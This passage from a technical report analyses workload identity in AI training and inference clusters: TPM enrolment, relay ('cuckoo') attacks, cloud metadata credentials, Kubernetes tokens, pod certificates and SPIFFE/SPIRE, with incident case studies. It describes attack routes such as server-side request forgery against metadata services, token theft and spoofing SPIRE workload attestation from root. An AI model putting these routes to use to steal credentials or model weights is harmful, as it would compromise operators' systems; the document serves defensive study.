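An update can also leave a server unable to open its encrypted disk. A TPM can seal a secret, such as the disk's key, so that it releases the secret only while certain registers hold chosen values. If the operator installs a new kernel without resealing the key to the new values, the TPM may not release it after the restart.

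A TPM's DevID certificate remains valid through a firmware update, but a DICE-style key changes with the firmware, so an update invalidates the key's certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware specifications, calls this certificate deactivation.

### Enrolling a server by endorsement key or by DevID

Identity systems, including SPIRE, can use a TPM to decide whether to admit a server. The operator can rely on the endorsement key that every TPM already has or issue a DevID to each server. *TPM Device Identity*, SPIRL's documentation for its commercial workload-identity system, says endorsement keys require no setup on each host but identify only the chip. How much work either method takes and what it proves depend on how the operator decides which keys to trust.

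| What the operator accepts | Work per server | What enrolment proves |
|---|---|---|
| Any endorsement key with a chosen manufacturer's certificate | None | The TPM is genuine, but it could be in anyone's computer |
| Endorsement keys on the operator's own list | Record one hash, and a new one if the TPM changes | The TPM is one of those on the list |
| A factory-installed DevID | Little or none, once the operator has loaded the manufacturer's certificates | The manufacturer certified this device, usually by serial number |
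| A DevID from the owner | Create a key in the TPM, sign a certificate and install the files | The owner enrolled this TPM under a name the owner can revoke |

A list keeps out an attacker's own computer but takes some work to maintain, even though the operator installs nothing on the servers.

SPIRL's DevID method combines three proofs. The TPM creates a new attestation key and uses it to certify that the DevID key is in the same chip. The server signs a nonce with the DevID key. The TPM then completes credential activation, which ties the attestation key to the endorsement key. The server's disk holds an encrypted copy of the DevID private key that only the original TPM can unlock, so the key can't be used from a copy of the files on another machine. But none of the three proofs includes the registers that record what booted, so a server with an altered kernel can pass all of them, and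 the operator needs a quote of those registers to detect the change.

A DevID from the factory spares the owner most of this work. *IDevID and IAK*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, explains that such keys let servers in distant offices enrol automatically. The enrolment service needs only the manufacturers' certificates. By default, it also accepts a server that presents just an endorsement key, so an operator who depends on the stronger proof has to change a setting. STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID provisioning profile ST1 description* covers a TPM whose DevID certificates are signed by the chip maker itself. If the company signs them before the chip goes into a server, they cannot include that server's serial number.

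An owner's certificate also depends on what the owner knew when signing it. If the owner enrols a compromised server over the network, the intruder may be able to substitute another machine's TPM. Fedorkow and colleagues mention physical inspection and programming in a secure location as an alternative. This adds work but removes the opportunity for substitution.

### The cuckoo attack

Parno describes a user who checks a computer with a trusted phone before entering a secret. Malware on the computer forwards the phone's challenge to another computer that the attacker owns. That computer's TPM is genuine, its registers show approved software, and it signs the phone's nonce. The malware passes the answer back, and the user trusts the infected computer. Parno named this the cuckoo attack.

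The same thing can happen in a data centre. A verifier sends a nonce to a server running an altered kernel, and the server forwards it to a clean machine that answers attestation requests. The returned quote is genuine, and the nonce doesn't help because it prevents the reuse of old quotes and this one is new. If the verifier does not check which machine produced the quote, the altered server may receive the decryption key for a model's weights.

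Parno wrote the user's reasoning as logical rules and derived the contradiction that the computer is both trusted and untrusted. Under the faulty rule, the user accepts a computer's own claim about which TPM it contains. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes work that separates two checks. Existence checking uses ordinary attestation to show that a suitable TPM exists somewhere, and residence checking shows that it is inside the device in question.

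Newer systems still face this problem. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a protocol that lets a program in a trusted execution environment check its client. The program cannot contact the client machine's attestation service directly, so its request has to pass through the client application. An attacker who controls that application can relay the request elsewhere. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who obtains a genuine attestation report from an accessible machine and presents it with a certificate chain that another organisation has published. Both documents are valid, so a verifier accepts them unless it checks that they concern the same machine.

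### Defences against relaying

To check that a TPM is inside the computer being attested, a verifier can time the response and reject one that takes too long. Parno found this infeasible because TPMs of the time needed half a second or more to sign, with considerable variation, and light can circle the earth almost four times in half a second. Faster chips do not solve the problem inside a data centre, because forwarding a message to the next rack takes a small fraction of a millisecond, which normal variation in signing time can easily hide. Disconnecting the computer from the network does not solve it either, because an attacker who owns a TPM may be able to extract its private key and give it to the malware, which can then imitate the chip offline.

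A physical connection is more reliable. Parno's preferred solution is a special port through which an external device can communicate directly with the TPM, so that malware cannot interfere. He thought manufacturers were unlikely to agree on one, and someone would have to visit each server to use it. That might be acceptable once, at enrolment, but not for routine checks of a large cluster.

If the verifier has an inventory of the public keys of the TPMs in its servers, it rejects quotes from any other TPM. *SGXIO* (2017) applies this within one computer. An enclave that checks the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps the TPM's attestation key in sealed storage and accepts quotes only from that key.

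For a cluster, the inventory has to record which server each key belongs to. A list of approved keys alone would stop a relay to the attacker's own machine, but not to a clean server elsewhere in the cluster, whose key is also on the list. Parno adds that a certificate from a trusted third party only moves the problem to the third party, which also has to establish which TPM is in which computer.

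A verifier also needs to know that whatever it sends next will reach the machine that produced the quote. In Fedorkow and colleagues' procedure, the verifier connects through TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, and the server authenticates the connection with its DevID key. The attestation key's certificate must contain the same serial number as the DevID certificate and come from the same manufacturer. If an altered server forwards a clean server's quote, the serial numbers differ and the verifier rejects the quote. If the altered server forwards the entire connection, the encryption ends at the clean server, so the altered one can't read the traffic.

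Combining the inventory with the channel works well against an intruder who has only network access, if the verifier performs all the checks. It does not protect against someone who moves the chip. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a stolen TPM with an authentic DevID can make a counterfeit device indistinguishable from the original. With *simTPM* (2019), a design for a TPM on a phone's SIM card, for example, whoever puts the card into another phone can extend the registers with any sequence of measurements, and so obtain false quotes and secrets sealed to the approved software.

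### Compromise after boot

An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running service doesn't need to relay anything, because the server's own quote still shows approved software. *Remote Attestation* describes a related attack, in which someone modifies a program after it has been checked and loaded into memory but before it runs.

The Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) extends the record past boot by measuring programs as they launch. If an intruder starts a new program from a file, the file's hash goes into a register and stays there until the next restart. But IMA doesn't record code injected into a running process or commands typed into an approved shell. Fedorkow and colleagues include launch measurements in their procedure but leave continuous checking of running programs to further research.

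Restarting a server can remove an intruder who exists only in memory, and a new quote then shows whether the bootloader or kernel has changed. However, the intruder may return through the same flaw, and a restart can interrupt a training job that depends on the server. In the example cluster, a TPM key in each server would leave the intruder with the same three identities as a PUF key would. The intruder could use them only through the captured server, whose quotes would still pass.

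## Cloud and Kubernetes tokens: workload identity as a copyable string

A key inside a TPM works only through the server that contains the chip. Programs in a cloud cluster usually authenticate to other services with a string that an intruder can copy and use from another computer. The cloud provider's metadata service issues instance credentials, which belong to the node, and Kubernetes issues service account tokens, which name the workload.

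### Instance credentials from the metadata service

Cloud providers rent out virtual machines, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls instances. A program on an instance can look up facts about the machine, such as its hostname, by sending a web request to the metadata service at a fixed local address. The operator can also assign the instance a role, a named set of permissions in the cloud, and the metadata service then gives out temporary credentials for that role. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* points out that these credentials give access to every AWS interface the role may use.

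The metadata service does not distinguish between the programs on a node. Suppose the operator of the example cluster relies on instance roles alone and wants to run any inference service on any of the 40 inference servers. The role for those servers must then allow access to the weights of all six models. An intruder who breaks into one container, even without administrator rights, may be able to read all six, although the server runs only three of the services.

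An attacker may be able to get the credentials without running code on the server. Some web applications fetch any address that a user supplies, for example to show a preview of a linked page. In a server-side request forgery, the attacker supplies the metadata service's address and the application returns the credentials. Datadog Security Labs found several reports of metadata-related flaws on HackerOne, where researchers report security problems, including two critical ones that affected the US Department of Defense.

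The second version of the AWS service, IMDSv2, makes this much harder. A program must first send an HTTP PUT request to get a session token, then include that token in a header when it asks for metadata (InfoQ, 2023). An attacker who controls only the address that an application fetches usually can't change the request type or add a header. An intruder who already runs code on the server can do both, so IMDSv2 does not stop them.

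The operator can also limit how many network hops the reply containing the session token may travel. A limit of one usually keeps the token from containers that have their own virtual network, because that network adds a hop. But AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* explains that if the operator marks a machine image as requiring IMDSv2, instances launched from it have a limit of two, which lets those containers receive the token.

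AWS describes both versions of its instance metadata service as secure and the second as an additional layer of protection. But an attacker can still use the first version wherever it stays on. The monitoring company Datadog found that 21% of instances enforced IMDSv2 in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Its *State of Cloud Security* reports that the average organisation enforced it on 47% of its instances in 2024, so organisations with many instances tended to enforce it on a smaller share of them. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that the share of instances enforcing it reached about half in 2025, with older instances lagging behind.

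AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* explains that account-wide enforcement blocks the launch of new instances with the first version enabled but leaves existing ones alone. This is partly why old instances lag. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud enforce similar protection by default, according to Datadog. Datadog's figures cover servers of every kind, so adoption in AI clusters may be higher or lower.

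### One token, from issue to cloud storage

Kubernetes gives each pod a service account, a named identity to which the operator grants permissions. The API server, the program through which every component reads and changes the cluster's state, signs a JSON Web Token for that account. The kubelet, an agent on each node that starts and monitors pods, delivers the token to the pod.

In the example cluster, suppose that an inference service loads its model's weights from storage in AWS:

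1. Kubernetes assigns one of the service's pods to a server. The kubelet on that server asks the API server for a token and names its intended recipient, called the audience. Here the audience is AWS's Security Token Service.
2. The API server checks that the pod belongs on that server. It signs a token that contains the service account's name, the audience, an expiry time, and the names and unique identifiers of the pod and the node.
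3. The kubelet writes the token to a file inside the container and replaces it before it expires.
4. The program reads the file and sends the token to the Security Token Service, along with the name of the AWS role it wants.
5. The Security Token Service verifies the signature with the cluster's public key, checks the audience and expiry time, and compares the service account's name with the role's trust policy. If everything matches, it returns temporary AWS credentials.
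6. The program uses those credentials to read the weights.

The exchange in steps 4 and 5 uses OpenID Connect federation, in which a cloud accepts identities signed by an outside issuer. With it, the operator doesn't have to store a permanent AWS key on every server. Pods rely on service account tokens for access to all the largest cloud providers, according to the announcement of Kubernetes 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). AWS accepts any token with a valid signature, so a thief who stole the API server's issuer key could impersonate any service account.

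The trust policy determines how much protection federation gives. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) gives an example policy that lets a GitHub build job assume an AWS role only if the job's token names one particular repository and its main branch. Avirneni warns that each repository or job needs its own mapping to a role, and that these mappings become hard to audit as their number grows. The mappings also break when a team reorganises its build jobs, and each cloud provider handles federation differently.

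A token's audience prevents some misuse. A compromised Security Token Service could not use the inference service's token with the API server, which would reject a token meant for AWS. But if several services accept the same audience, any of them can copy a token it receives and use it with the others.

A copied token works only until it expires, but exchanging it for AWS credentials can extend a thief's access. If the token and the credentials each last an hour, a thief who copies a new token and exchanges it just before it expires has access for almost two hours.

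A token's tie to its pod is weaker outside the cluster than inside it. The API server checks that the pod still exists, so deleting the pod invalidates its token there. An outside service that checks only the signature, audience and expiry time still accepts the token until it expires, and AWS credentials that the program has already obtained keep working. After a break-in, the operator therefore also has to revoke access in the cloud or wait for the token and credentials to expire.

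Kubernetes added the node's details to the token because a thief can replay a stolen token from another machine. *KEP-4193*, the design document, explains that a recipient can compare the node named in the token with a node identity that the caller proves separately, for example with a TPM key. The recipient has to make that comparison because the API server still checks only the pod. The change also gave each token a unique identifier that appears in the API server's audit log. An administrator who sees suspicious requests can use this identifier to find out who originally requested the token.

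### What a node may request for its pods

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can read the kubelet's credential and send requests as that kubelet. Kubernetes therefore limits what a kubelet may request. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, the node authoriser, a component of the API server, lets a kubelet read secrets and configuration data only for pods assigned to its node. Since version 1.34, it has also stopped kubelets from reading pods on other nodes. The NodeRestriction plugin also stops a kubelet from changing other nodes and their pods or requesting tokens for pods that run elsewhere.

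Where these limits hold, the intruder on one inference server in the example cluster reaches three of the seven identities, the same number as with a TPM key. But the intruder can copy the three tokens and use them from any computer until they expire, and the kubelet keeps delivering new ones for as long as the break-in lasts.

The intruder can also gain more identities over time. If another server fails and Kubernetes moves a pod of a fourth inference service to the captured server, the intruder gains that service's identity too.

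The limits apply only to kubelets whose credentials identify their node. Kubernetes documentation warns that some deployments use credentials that do not follow the required naming scheme, and NodeRestriction does not limit requests from those kubelets. If all 100 kubelets in the example cluster shared one credential with broad permissions, an intruder on any server could request tokens for all seven workloads.

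An agent that runs on every node, such as one that manages the network or collects logs, can undo the limits even when every kubelet has the right credential. All copies of the agent share one service account, and the operator may grant its permissions for the whole cluster because each copy needs them on its own node. If the agent may create pods anywhere, an intruder can take its token from the captured server and start a pod under the training job's service account. Kubernetes then delivers the training job's token to the new pod, where the intruder can read it. The intruder can repeat this for the other services to get all seven identities.

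Speakers at KubeCon 2024, the main Kubernetes conference, warned in their talk's abstract that one rogue node can lead to a complete takeover of the cluster in this way. They proposed using the node name in newer tokens to restrict each copy of an agent to changing resources on its own node. This requires the operator to write a rule, called an admission policy, that the API server applies to the agent's requests. To find out whether the intruder can reach three identities or seven, the operator therefore has to examine the permissions of every agent on the node as well as the node authoriser's settings.

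### A theft through a build system's token

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how intruders stole several million dollars from a cryptocurrency organisation in 2025. Google attributes the theft with moderate confidence to a group working for North Korea. The intruders persuaded a developer to download a file, supposedly for an open-source project. The developer copied it from a personal device to a work computer, where opening it installed a backdoor. The intruders then entered the organisation's Google Cloud environment, probably through the developer's open sessions and stored credentials.

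They changed the settings of the software that automatically builds and installs programs so that it wrote service account tokens to its logs. One token belonged to a build-system account with extensive permissions. The intruders used that token to enter a pod that managed the cluster's network and had privileged access to its node. Google's investigators think the intruders used administrative permissions to escape the container and did not necessarily need to exploit a kernel flaw. From there they reached a program that handled customer accounts and found a permanent database password in its environment variables. They used the password to reset customers' login details and then withdrew the money.

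The intruders used the token to install another backdoor before it expired. The node authoriser could not help because it restricts kubelets and this token belonged to a service account. Narrower permissions for the build system would have helped more, as would replacing the stored password with a short-lived database credential.

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intrusion at a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 that is probably the same one. Neither company names the victim, but in both accounts the intruders began with a developer's computer, stole the token of a powerful build-system account and took millions. The accounts differ on how the intruders got the token. Unit 42 says they used the developer's cloud session to start a malicious pod in the production cluster, and that the pod exposed the token.

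Federation did not prevent a similar escalation in another 2025 case in Google Cloud's report. Malicious code in a popular software package stole a developer's GitHub token. The intruders used it to get the credentials of a GitHub service account, then used the trust between GitHub and AWS to obtain temporary AWS credentials. The role behind those credentials could create other roles, so they created one with full administrator rights. Less than 72 hours after stealing the token, they controlled the victim's AWS environment. They then copied data and destroyed production servers. They did not need to forge a token or steal a permanent AWS key, because they controlled an account that AWS was configured to trust.

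### How common is token theft?

Unit 42 reports that it saw suspicious activity related to potential theft of service account tokens in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. The figure comes from Palo Alto Networks' monitoring, so it may not represent organisations that use other products or none. It also counts suspected thefts, so some of the activity may have been harmless.

The same report states that Kubernetes-related operations by attackers, including token theft, increased 282% in a year. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) presented this as a rise in attack attempts. The appendix to Unit 42's report shows that the increase was in alerts, which rose from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025, and one attack can set off many alerts.

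December 2025 accounts for 275,210 alerts, or 59% of the year's total. Unit 42 attributes this to React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites that became public on 3 December and that attackers began to use against cloud services within days. Leaving out December in both years reduces the increase from 282% to 70%. The 50 customers with the most alerts accounted for 97.6% of the 2025 total, so the increase is weak evidence about the average organisation.

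Unit 42 reports that attackers who exploited React2Shell ran commands inside containers, copied service account tokens and collected cloud credentials from environment variables and metadata services. It also describes VoidLink, a malware framework with a component that targets the directory where Kubernetes normally stores these tokens. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft investigation, reports credential theft in attacks on exposed AI workloads, including gateways built with LiteLLM, which forwards users' requests to AI models.

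Unit 42 recommends short-lived tokens that stop working when their pod is deleted. These are a clear improvement on older Kubernetes tokens, which stayed valid indefinitely. But Google Cloud's account of the cryptocurrency theft shows that intruders can create another way in before a token expires.

### Binding a token to a key

A service account token is a bearer token, and the pod has to give a copy to every service it authenticates to. Kubernetes warns that each recipient can pose as the pod, and describes limiting the token's lifetime and audience and binding it to a pod as partial defences.

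The IETF standard RFC 8705 uses certificates to add proof of possession to tokens. The issuer puts a hash of the sender's certificate in the token. The sender then connects to the service through mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the private keys, and the service checks the sender's certificate against the hash. A thief who has only the token cannot use it. The method is harder to use where a load balancer ends the TLS connection in front of the service, because the load balancer must then pass the certificate on reliably.

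Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published as RFC 9449, works inside the web request and needs no client certificate. The issuer puts a hash of the sender's public key in the token. For each request, the sender signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token. Someone who copies the token and the statement from a log can at most repeat a request to the same address, and the service can refuse the repeat if it has stored the unique number or requires a new nonce. The signature does not cover the request body, so DPoP relies on TLS to protect it.

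Kubernetes service account tokens are all bearer tokens, so an operator cannot switch on DPoP or certificate binding for them. To use either method, the operator needs an issuer and receiving services that support it.

AWS credentials already use a form of proof of possession. The program signs each request with a secret key instead of sending the key to the storage service. However, the program receives the key as text from the metadata service or the Security Token Service, so an intruder on the server can copy it and sign requests from elsewhere.

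### Pod certificates

Pod certificates, a replacement for bearer tokens, became generally available in Kubernetes 1.37 in August 2026. When a pod starts, the kubelet creates a private key and asks the API server for a certificate in the pod's name. The API server verifies that the kubelet holds the private key, that the pod exists and that it is assigned to that kubelet's node. A program called a signer then issues the certificate. The kubelet writes the key and certificate to files that the pod can read, and renews them before they expire.

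The Kubernetes design document *KEP-4317* (2023) aims to avoid bearer tokens throughout the process of issuing certificates to pods, because a certificate obtained with a stolen token would be no safer than the token. The API server restricts each node to certificates for its own pods, so developers of signers do not have to enforce this limit. An intruder who captures a node can therefore obtain certificates only for pods on that node.

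Few clusters are likely to use pod certificates yet. Kubernetes does not include a signer for them, so operators have to install one from another source or write their own. In its announcement, the project offers a demonstration signer, Tinycert, but says it is not a full production solution. The project expects to add signers later, including one that issues certificates in the format SPIRE already uses. Applications also have to support mutual TLS and load new certificates when the kubelet replaces them.

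According to the design document, an intruder can extract the private key from a compromised pod or node because the key is in ordinary memory. Storing it in a hardware security module would prevent copying, but Kubernetes left this out of the design because the kubelet would need a new way to sign on a program's behalf. A copied key may also stay usable longer than a copied token. Pod certificates have a default maximum lifetime of 24 hours, and signers from outside the Kubernetes project can issue them for up to 91 days.

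The defences therefore stop different thefts:

| Theft | IMDSv2 | Audience, expiry and pod binding | Proof of possession, with the key in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web application fetches instance credentials for an attacker | Usually prevents it | Do not apply to instance credentials | Does not help, because the attacker gets the secret key too |
| A service account token leaks through a log or a recipient | Does not apply | Limit where and for how long the copy works | Makes the token useless by itself |
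| An intruder runs code in one pod | Protects instance credentials only if the hop limit keeps containers out | Limit each copy, but the intruder can read new tokens | Does not help, because the intruder can copy the key |
| An intruder has administrator rights on a node | Does not help | Limit each copy, but the kubelet keeps receiving new tokens | Does not help, because the intruder can copy the keys of every pod on the node |

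In the 2025 cryptocurrency theft, proof of possession would have made the tokens in the build system's logs useless without the matching private keys. But the intruders could already change the commands that the build system ran, so they could probably have printed those keys too, or used the build system to make requests with the tokens.

If the example cluster used pod certificates, the intruder would still get the same three identities where the node limit holds. With the default certificate lifetime, the three copied keys would work from any computer for up to a day after the operator shut the intruder out, unless the services that accept the certificates also checked a revocation list.

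## SPIFFE and SPIRE: workload identity issued through an attested node

Kubernetes issues pod certificates only to programs that it runs itself. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for naming workloads on any platform, and the SPIFFE Runtime Environment (SPIRE) is its reference implementation. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) traces the design to internal systems at Google, Facebook and Netflix. In SPIRE, a central server first decides whether to admit a node, and an agent on that node then identifies each program running there.

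### Names, documents and trust domains

A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address. In the example cluster, one inference service might have the ID spiffe://cluster.example/inference/a. Here, cluster.example is the trust domain, which covers all the workloads whose credentials can be verified with the same root keys. Vega recommends separate trust domains for different data centres and for environments with different security practices, such as testing and production.

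A workload proves its name with a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which an authority in the trust domain signs. Each SVID contains one SPIFFE ID. An X.509-SVID is a certificate with a matching private key, and two workloads can authenticate each other with theirs through mutual TLS. A JWT-SVID is a JSON Web Token used as a bearer token. Vega advises operators to use X.509-SVIDs wherever possible and JWT-SVIDs only where mutual TLS does not work, such as behind a load balancer.

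To check an SVID, a workload needs the trust domain's public keys, which SPIFFE calls a trust bundle. The bundle contains no secrets, but it must reach the workload unaltered. An attacker who adds a key to one workload's bundle can forge credentials for any identity, and that workload will accept them.

SPIFFE and SPIRE cover authentication only and leave authorisation to the services that receive an SVID.

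X.509-SVIDs last an hour by default, and the agent renews one when less than half its lifetime remains. If the signing server fails, the certificates already on the nodes stay valid for about half an hour or more. SPIFFE's *Solving the bottom turtle*, a book by people who work on the project, says that no lifetime suits every deployment, because a longer one gives operators more time to repair the server but also gives thieves more time to use a stolen key. An outage affects JWT-SVIDs sooner, because they last only five minutes by default and each one names its intended recipient, so the agent cannot prepare it before a program requests it.

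### How a program gets its certificate

A program that needs a credential usually has to authenticate to the system that issues it, which requires another credential. SPIRE avoids this problem with an agent on every node. The agent offers a local interface, the Workload API, that any program on the node can call without a credential. Because the agent runs on the same machine, it can identify the calling process through the operating system.

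The SPIRE server holds the signing keys and a list of registered workloads. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens on a node in AWS:

1. The agent starts and connects to the server. It verifies the server's certificate with a trust bundle that the operator installed in advance.
2. The agent presents proof of the node's identity, in this case an identity document that AWS has signed. The server checks the document with AWS, may look up other facts such as the machine's tags, and issues the agent an SVID of its own. This completes node attestation.
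3. The agent uses its SVID to authenticate, and the server sends it the list of workloads it may serve.
4. The agent requests a certificate for each workload on the list. The server signs the certificates, and the agent keeps them in a cache.
5. A program calls the Workload API. The agent gets the program's process ID from the kernel, then queries the kernel and the kubelet about that process. The answers may include its user account, pod, service account and container image.
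6. The agent compares the answers with the list and gives the program the matching certificate and private key. Steps 5 and 6 are workload attestation.

The program supplies none of the facts in step 5. SPIFFE's book warns that it is insecure to base a workload's identity on a property the workload can change.

An operator can require several properties at once. In Vega's example, a payments service qualifies only if it runs on a machine in a particular AWS security group, in a particular section of the Kubernetes cluster, under a particular service account and from a particular container image. The operator can also require a specific hash, which resembles a measurement but is reported by the node's own software. A program also keeps the same user account, pod and image if an intruder exploits it after it starts. These checks therefore can't fully achieve Vega's stated goal of continuously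 verifying every workload "for integrity".

### What each kind of node attestation proves

In the sequence above, the server signs the workloads' certificates in step 4, before any program has called the agent. Workload attestation only determines which process on the node receives an existing certificate. The server signs the certificates because it admitted the agent in step 2, so a workload's certificate can be no more trustworthy than the node attestation.

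An attacker who steals the enrolment secret for a new machine can use it to enrol a laptop running an altered agent. That agent can skip workload attestation, and the SPIRE server will still sign a certificate for every workload the operator assigned to that machine, including one whose registration requires an exact container image. The storage service cannot detect the fraud from the certificate, because a standard SVID contains the workload's name but not how SPIRE attested the node.

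The common methods, from weakest to strongest, differ in what the server learns and in whom the operator has to rely on:

| Method | What the server learns | What the operator relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Join token, a single-use secret from the SPIRE server | The agent has the secret | Careful delivery of the secret to the right machine |
| Kubernetes token for the agent's pod | Kubernetes issued a token to an agent in this cluster | The Kubernetes API server, and the rules on who may start pods |
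| Identity document signed by a cloud provider | The document describes a particular virtual machine | The provider, and the programs on that machine that can fetch the document |
| Key in a TPM | A particular enrolled chip signed the server's challenge | The chip, and the record of which server contains it |

A join token works on any Linux node, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*, but contains no information about the machine. SPIFFE's book describes the assurance a join token gives as "very limited" and dependent on how the operator handles the token. Each token works only once, which limits the damage from a theft. If a thief uses the token first, the real agent cannot enrol with it, and the operator has a chance to notice.

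When an agent presents a Kubernetes token, the SPIRE server checks with the API server that the token is valid. SPIFFE's book recommends short-lived tokens over the older, permanent kind. Even with short-lived tokens, SPIRE's identities depend on the cluster's administration, because someone who controls the API server, or who is allowed to start pods under the agent's service account, may be able to enrol a false agent.

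A cloud provider's document avoids that dependence because the provider vouches for the machine separately from Kubernetes. However, an intruder inside a container may be able to fetch the document from the metadata service. The ranking of these two methods is therefore less certain than the positions of the join token and the TPM, and depends on whether an intruder could more easily control pods or reach the metadata service.

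A key in a TPM is hard to copy to another machine. As with DevID enrolment, though, the server has no evidence about the node's software unless it also checks a quote. Segat mentions an experimental plugin that adds this check, so that SPIRE issues identities on a node only if the Keylime attestation system has accepted the node's state. Other proposals attach hardware evidence to individual workloads.

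SPIFFE's book recommends proving a node's identity through several independent mechanisms. But it also says that an agent can load only one node attestation plugin, although the agent can load many workload attestation plugins. An operator who wants to use both a cloud document and a TPM key might therefore have to write a plugin that combines them.

None of these attestation methods protects the certificates issued afterward. A TPM makes it harder for a false node to join, but the agent still sends each program its private key over a local connection, and the key then sits in ordinary memory, as a pod certificate's key does.

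An agent can also hold a valid certificate months after its node was last attested. Node attestation takes place when the agent first starts, and Vega explains that agents may then renew their own certificates without attesting again, partly because some attestation methods are safe to use only once.

### Registration entries and the reach of one node

The server's list consists of registration entries, each of which gives a workload's SPIFFE ID, the properties the agent must find (called selectors), and a parent ID that determines which agents may serve the workload. In one of SPIFFE's examples, the entry for a web front end has a single node, "x", as its parent and applies to processes that run under a particular group number.

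Each registration entry has only one parent, according to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*. The parent can be the ID of one agent or an alias for a group of nodes that share a property, such as membership of the same Kubernetes cluster. When an agent connects, the server finds the entries whose parent is that agent or one of its groups, then the entries whose parents are among those, and so on. The agent receives all of these entries, whether or not the workloads they describe are running on its node.

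An intruder with root, meaning full administrator rights, on one inference server in the example cluster can therefore reach between three and seven identities, depending on how the operator chose the parents. Suppose that 20 of the 40 inference servers run the first three services and the other 20 run the remaining three. The operator could register the seven workloads in any of these ways:

| Parents of the workload entries | Entries needed | Identities within the intruder's reach |
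|---|---|---|
| Each server separately | 180 | 3 |
| Three groups: two of 20 inference servers, one of 60 training servers | 10 | 3 |
| Two groups: all 40 inference servers, all 60 training servers | 9 | 6 |
| One group of all 100 servers | 8 | 7 |

The first row has 120 entries for the running copies of the inference services and 60 for the training job's servers. Each of the other rows has seven workload entries and one entry for each group. Using one group for the whole cluster instead of three saves the operator little work but more than doubles the intruder's reach. With a single group, the captured server's agent holds a certificate for the training job, which has never run there. Agents also check for changes every five seconds by default, so the intruder could soon get the identity of any workload the operator adds later.

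Narrow groups of servers are harder to maintain if Kubernetes can move pods to any server. A service that moves outside its group cannot get an SVID there until someone changes the registration entries. SPIFFE's book recommends automating registration in large deployments and describes an extension that creates entries as pods appear. The operator then has to protect the extension too, since it can change which workloads get which identities.

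Kubernetes' own pod certificates don't need a separate list of which workloads belong on which node, because the API server already knows where each pod runs. A captured node can therefore expose more identities in a SPIRE installation with one cluster-wide parent than it would with the Kubernetes feature.

An intruder who copies workloads' keys can use them from any computer for up to an hour after the operator closes the break-in, compared with up to a day for pod certificates with the default maximum lifetime. The agent's own key may be more useful to an intruder, because an agent can renew its certificate without attesting the node again. Someone who copied that key might be able to keep requesting SVIDs from another computer, so after a break-in the operator should revoke the agent's access at the SPIRE server as well as clean the node.

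### Unit 42's test of a captured node

In *The Machine With Many Faces*, Garzi (2026) tested for Unit 42 whether workload attestation protects programs from an intruder with root on their node. He registered a workload in a Kubernetes cluster and confirmed that its pod could get its identity from the SPIRE agent. A request from the host failed because the agent found no matching entry. Garzi then used root access to make one of his own processes look like the workload to the agent, which issued the process a valid token in the workload's name.

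Garzi concludes that root on a node is enough to obtain the identity of any workload there. The SPIRE agent relies on the operating system for facts about each caller, and root can falsify those facts. The method did not break any cryptography or require control of the SPIRE server. As of September 2026, Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. It published a tool that shows defenders how many identities a captured node would expose.

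An intruder with root could already steal a workload's keys by reading its memory. Garzi's technique is simpler because the intruder does not have to find the key inside each program, and the agent keeps issuing new credentials after the old ones expire. The requests go through the normal interface and may be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, so the lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the technique.

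The name of the published entry's parent refers to the SPIRE agent's service account, not to a single node, and looks like an alias for every agent in the cluster. If so, the captured node's agent would also have received entries for workloads on other nodes, as in the last row of the table above. Garzi reports results only for workloads on the same node, so the test does not show whether the intruder could also have obtained the identities of workloads on other nodes.

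Garzi advises organisations to treat root access to a node as a compromise of every identity assigned to that node. He recommends restricting containers that have privileged access to their node, limiting direct access to the host, and relying less on selectors that are easy to falsify. The first two measures make it harder for an intruder to get root. Better selectors help against a malicious program with ordinary rights, but they offer little protection against an intruder with root, because the agent still gets its information from software the intruder controls.

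### A node is trusted for what it hosts

SPIRE's designers had already described this limit. SPIFFE's book says that anyone who compromises an agent can get any identity the agent may manage, and it advises operators to choose parent IDs as narrowly as they reasonably can. The designers assume that a workload may be hostile at any time, which puts an attacker "only one or two attacks away" from controlling its node, and they want the rest of the system to survive if that happens. The server therefore trusts each agent only for the workloads that belong on its node.

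Garzi's study therefore demonstrates a known assumption more than it reveals a flaw in SPIRE. It is still useful because an operator could easily take "workload attestation" to mean that workloads are protected from their own node. The book discusses an intruder who takes over the agent, but the study shows that an unmodified agent gives the same result if the intruder controls the operating system beneath it.

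The designers' position holds only if an intruder cannot move from one agent to the next. Agents have no way to communicate with each other, which limits the spread of an attack. But if every agent offers performance statistics over the network, a flaw in the code that serves them could let an intruder take over one agent after another. SPIFFE's book strongly discourages exposing agents to incoming connections for this reason.

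An operator can also put fewer workloads on each node. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* documents a commercial product that runs containers in separate virtual machines, called zones, and gives each zone its own SPIRE agent. The SPIRE server checks with Edera's software on the host that the software launched the zone. The reply includes hashes of the zone's kernel and initial boot files, so an entry can require an exact boot image. If each of the three services on the captured server had its own zone, an intruder with root in one zone would get one identity instead of three, provided the entries had separate parents. But the host's software supplies the hashes, so an intruder who controls the host could presumably falsify them.

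### The server that signs everything

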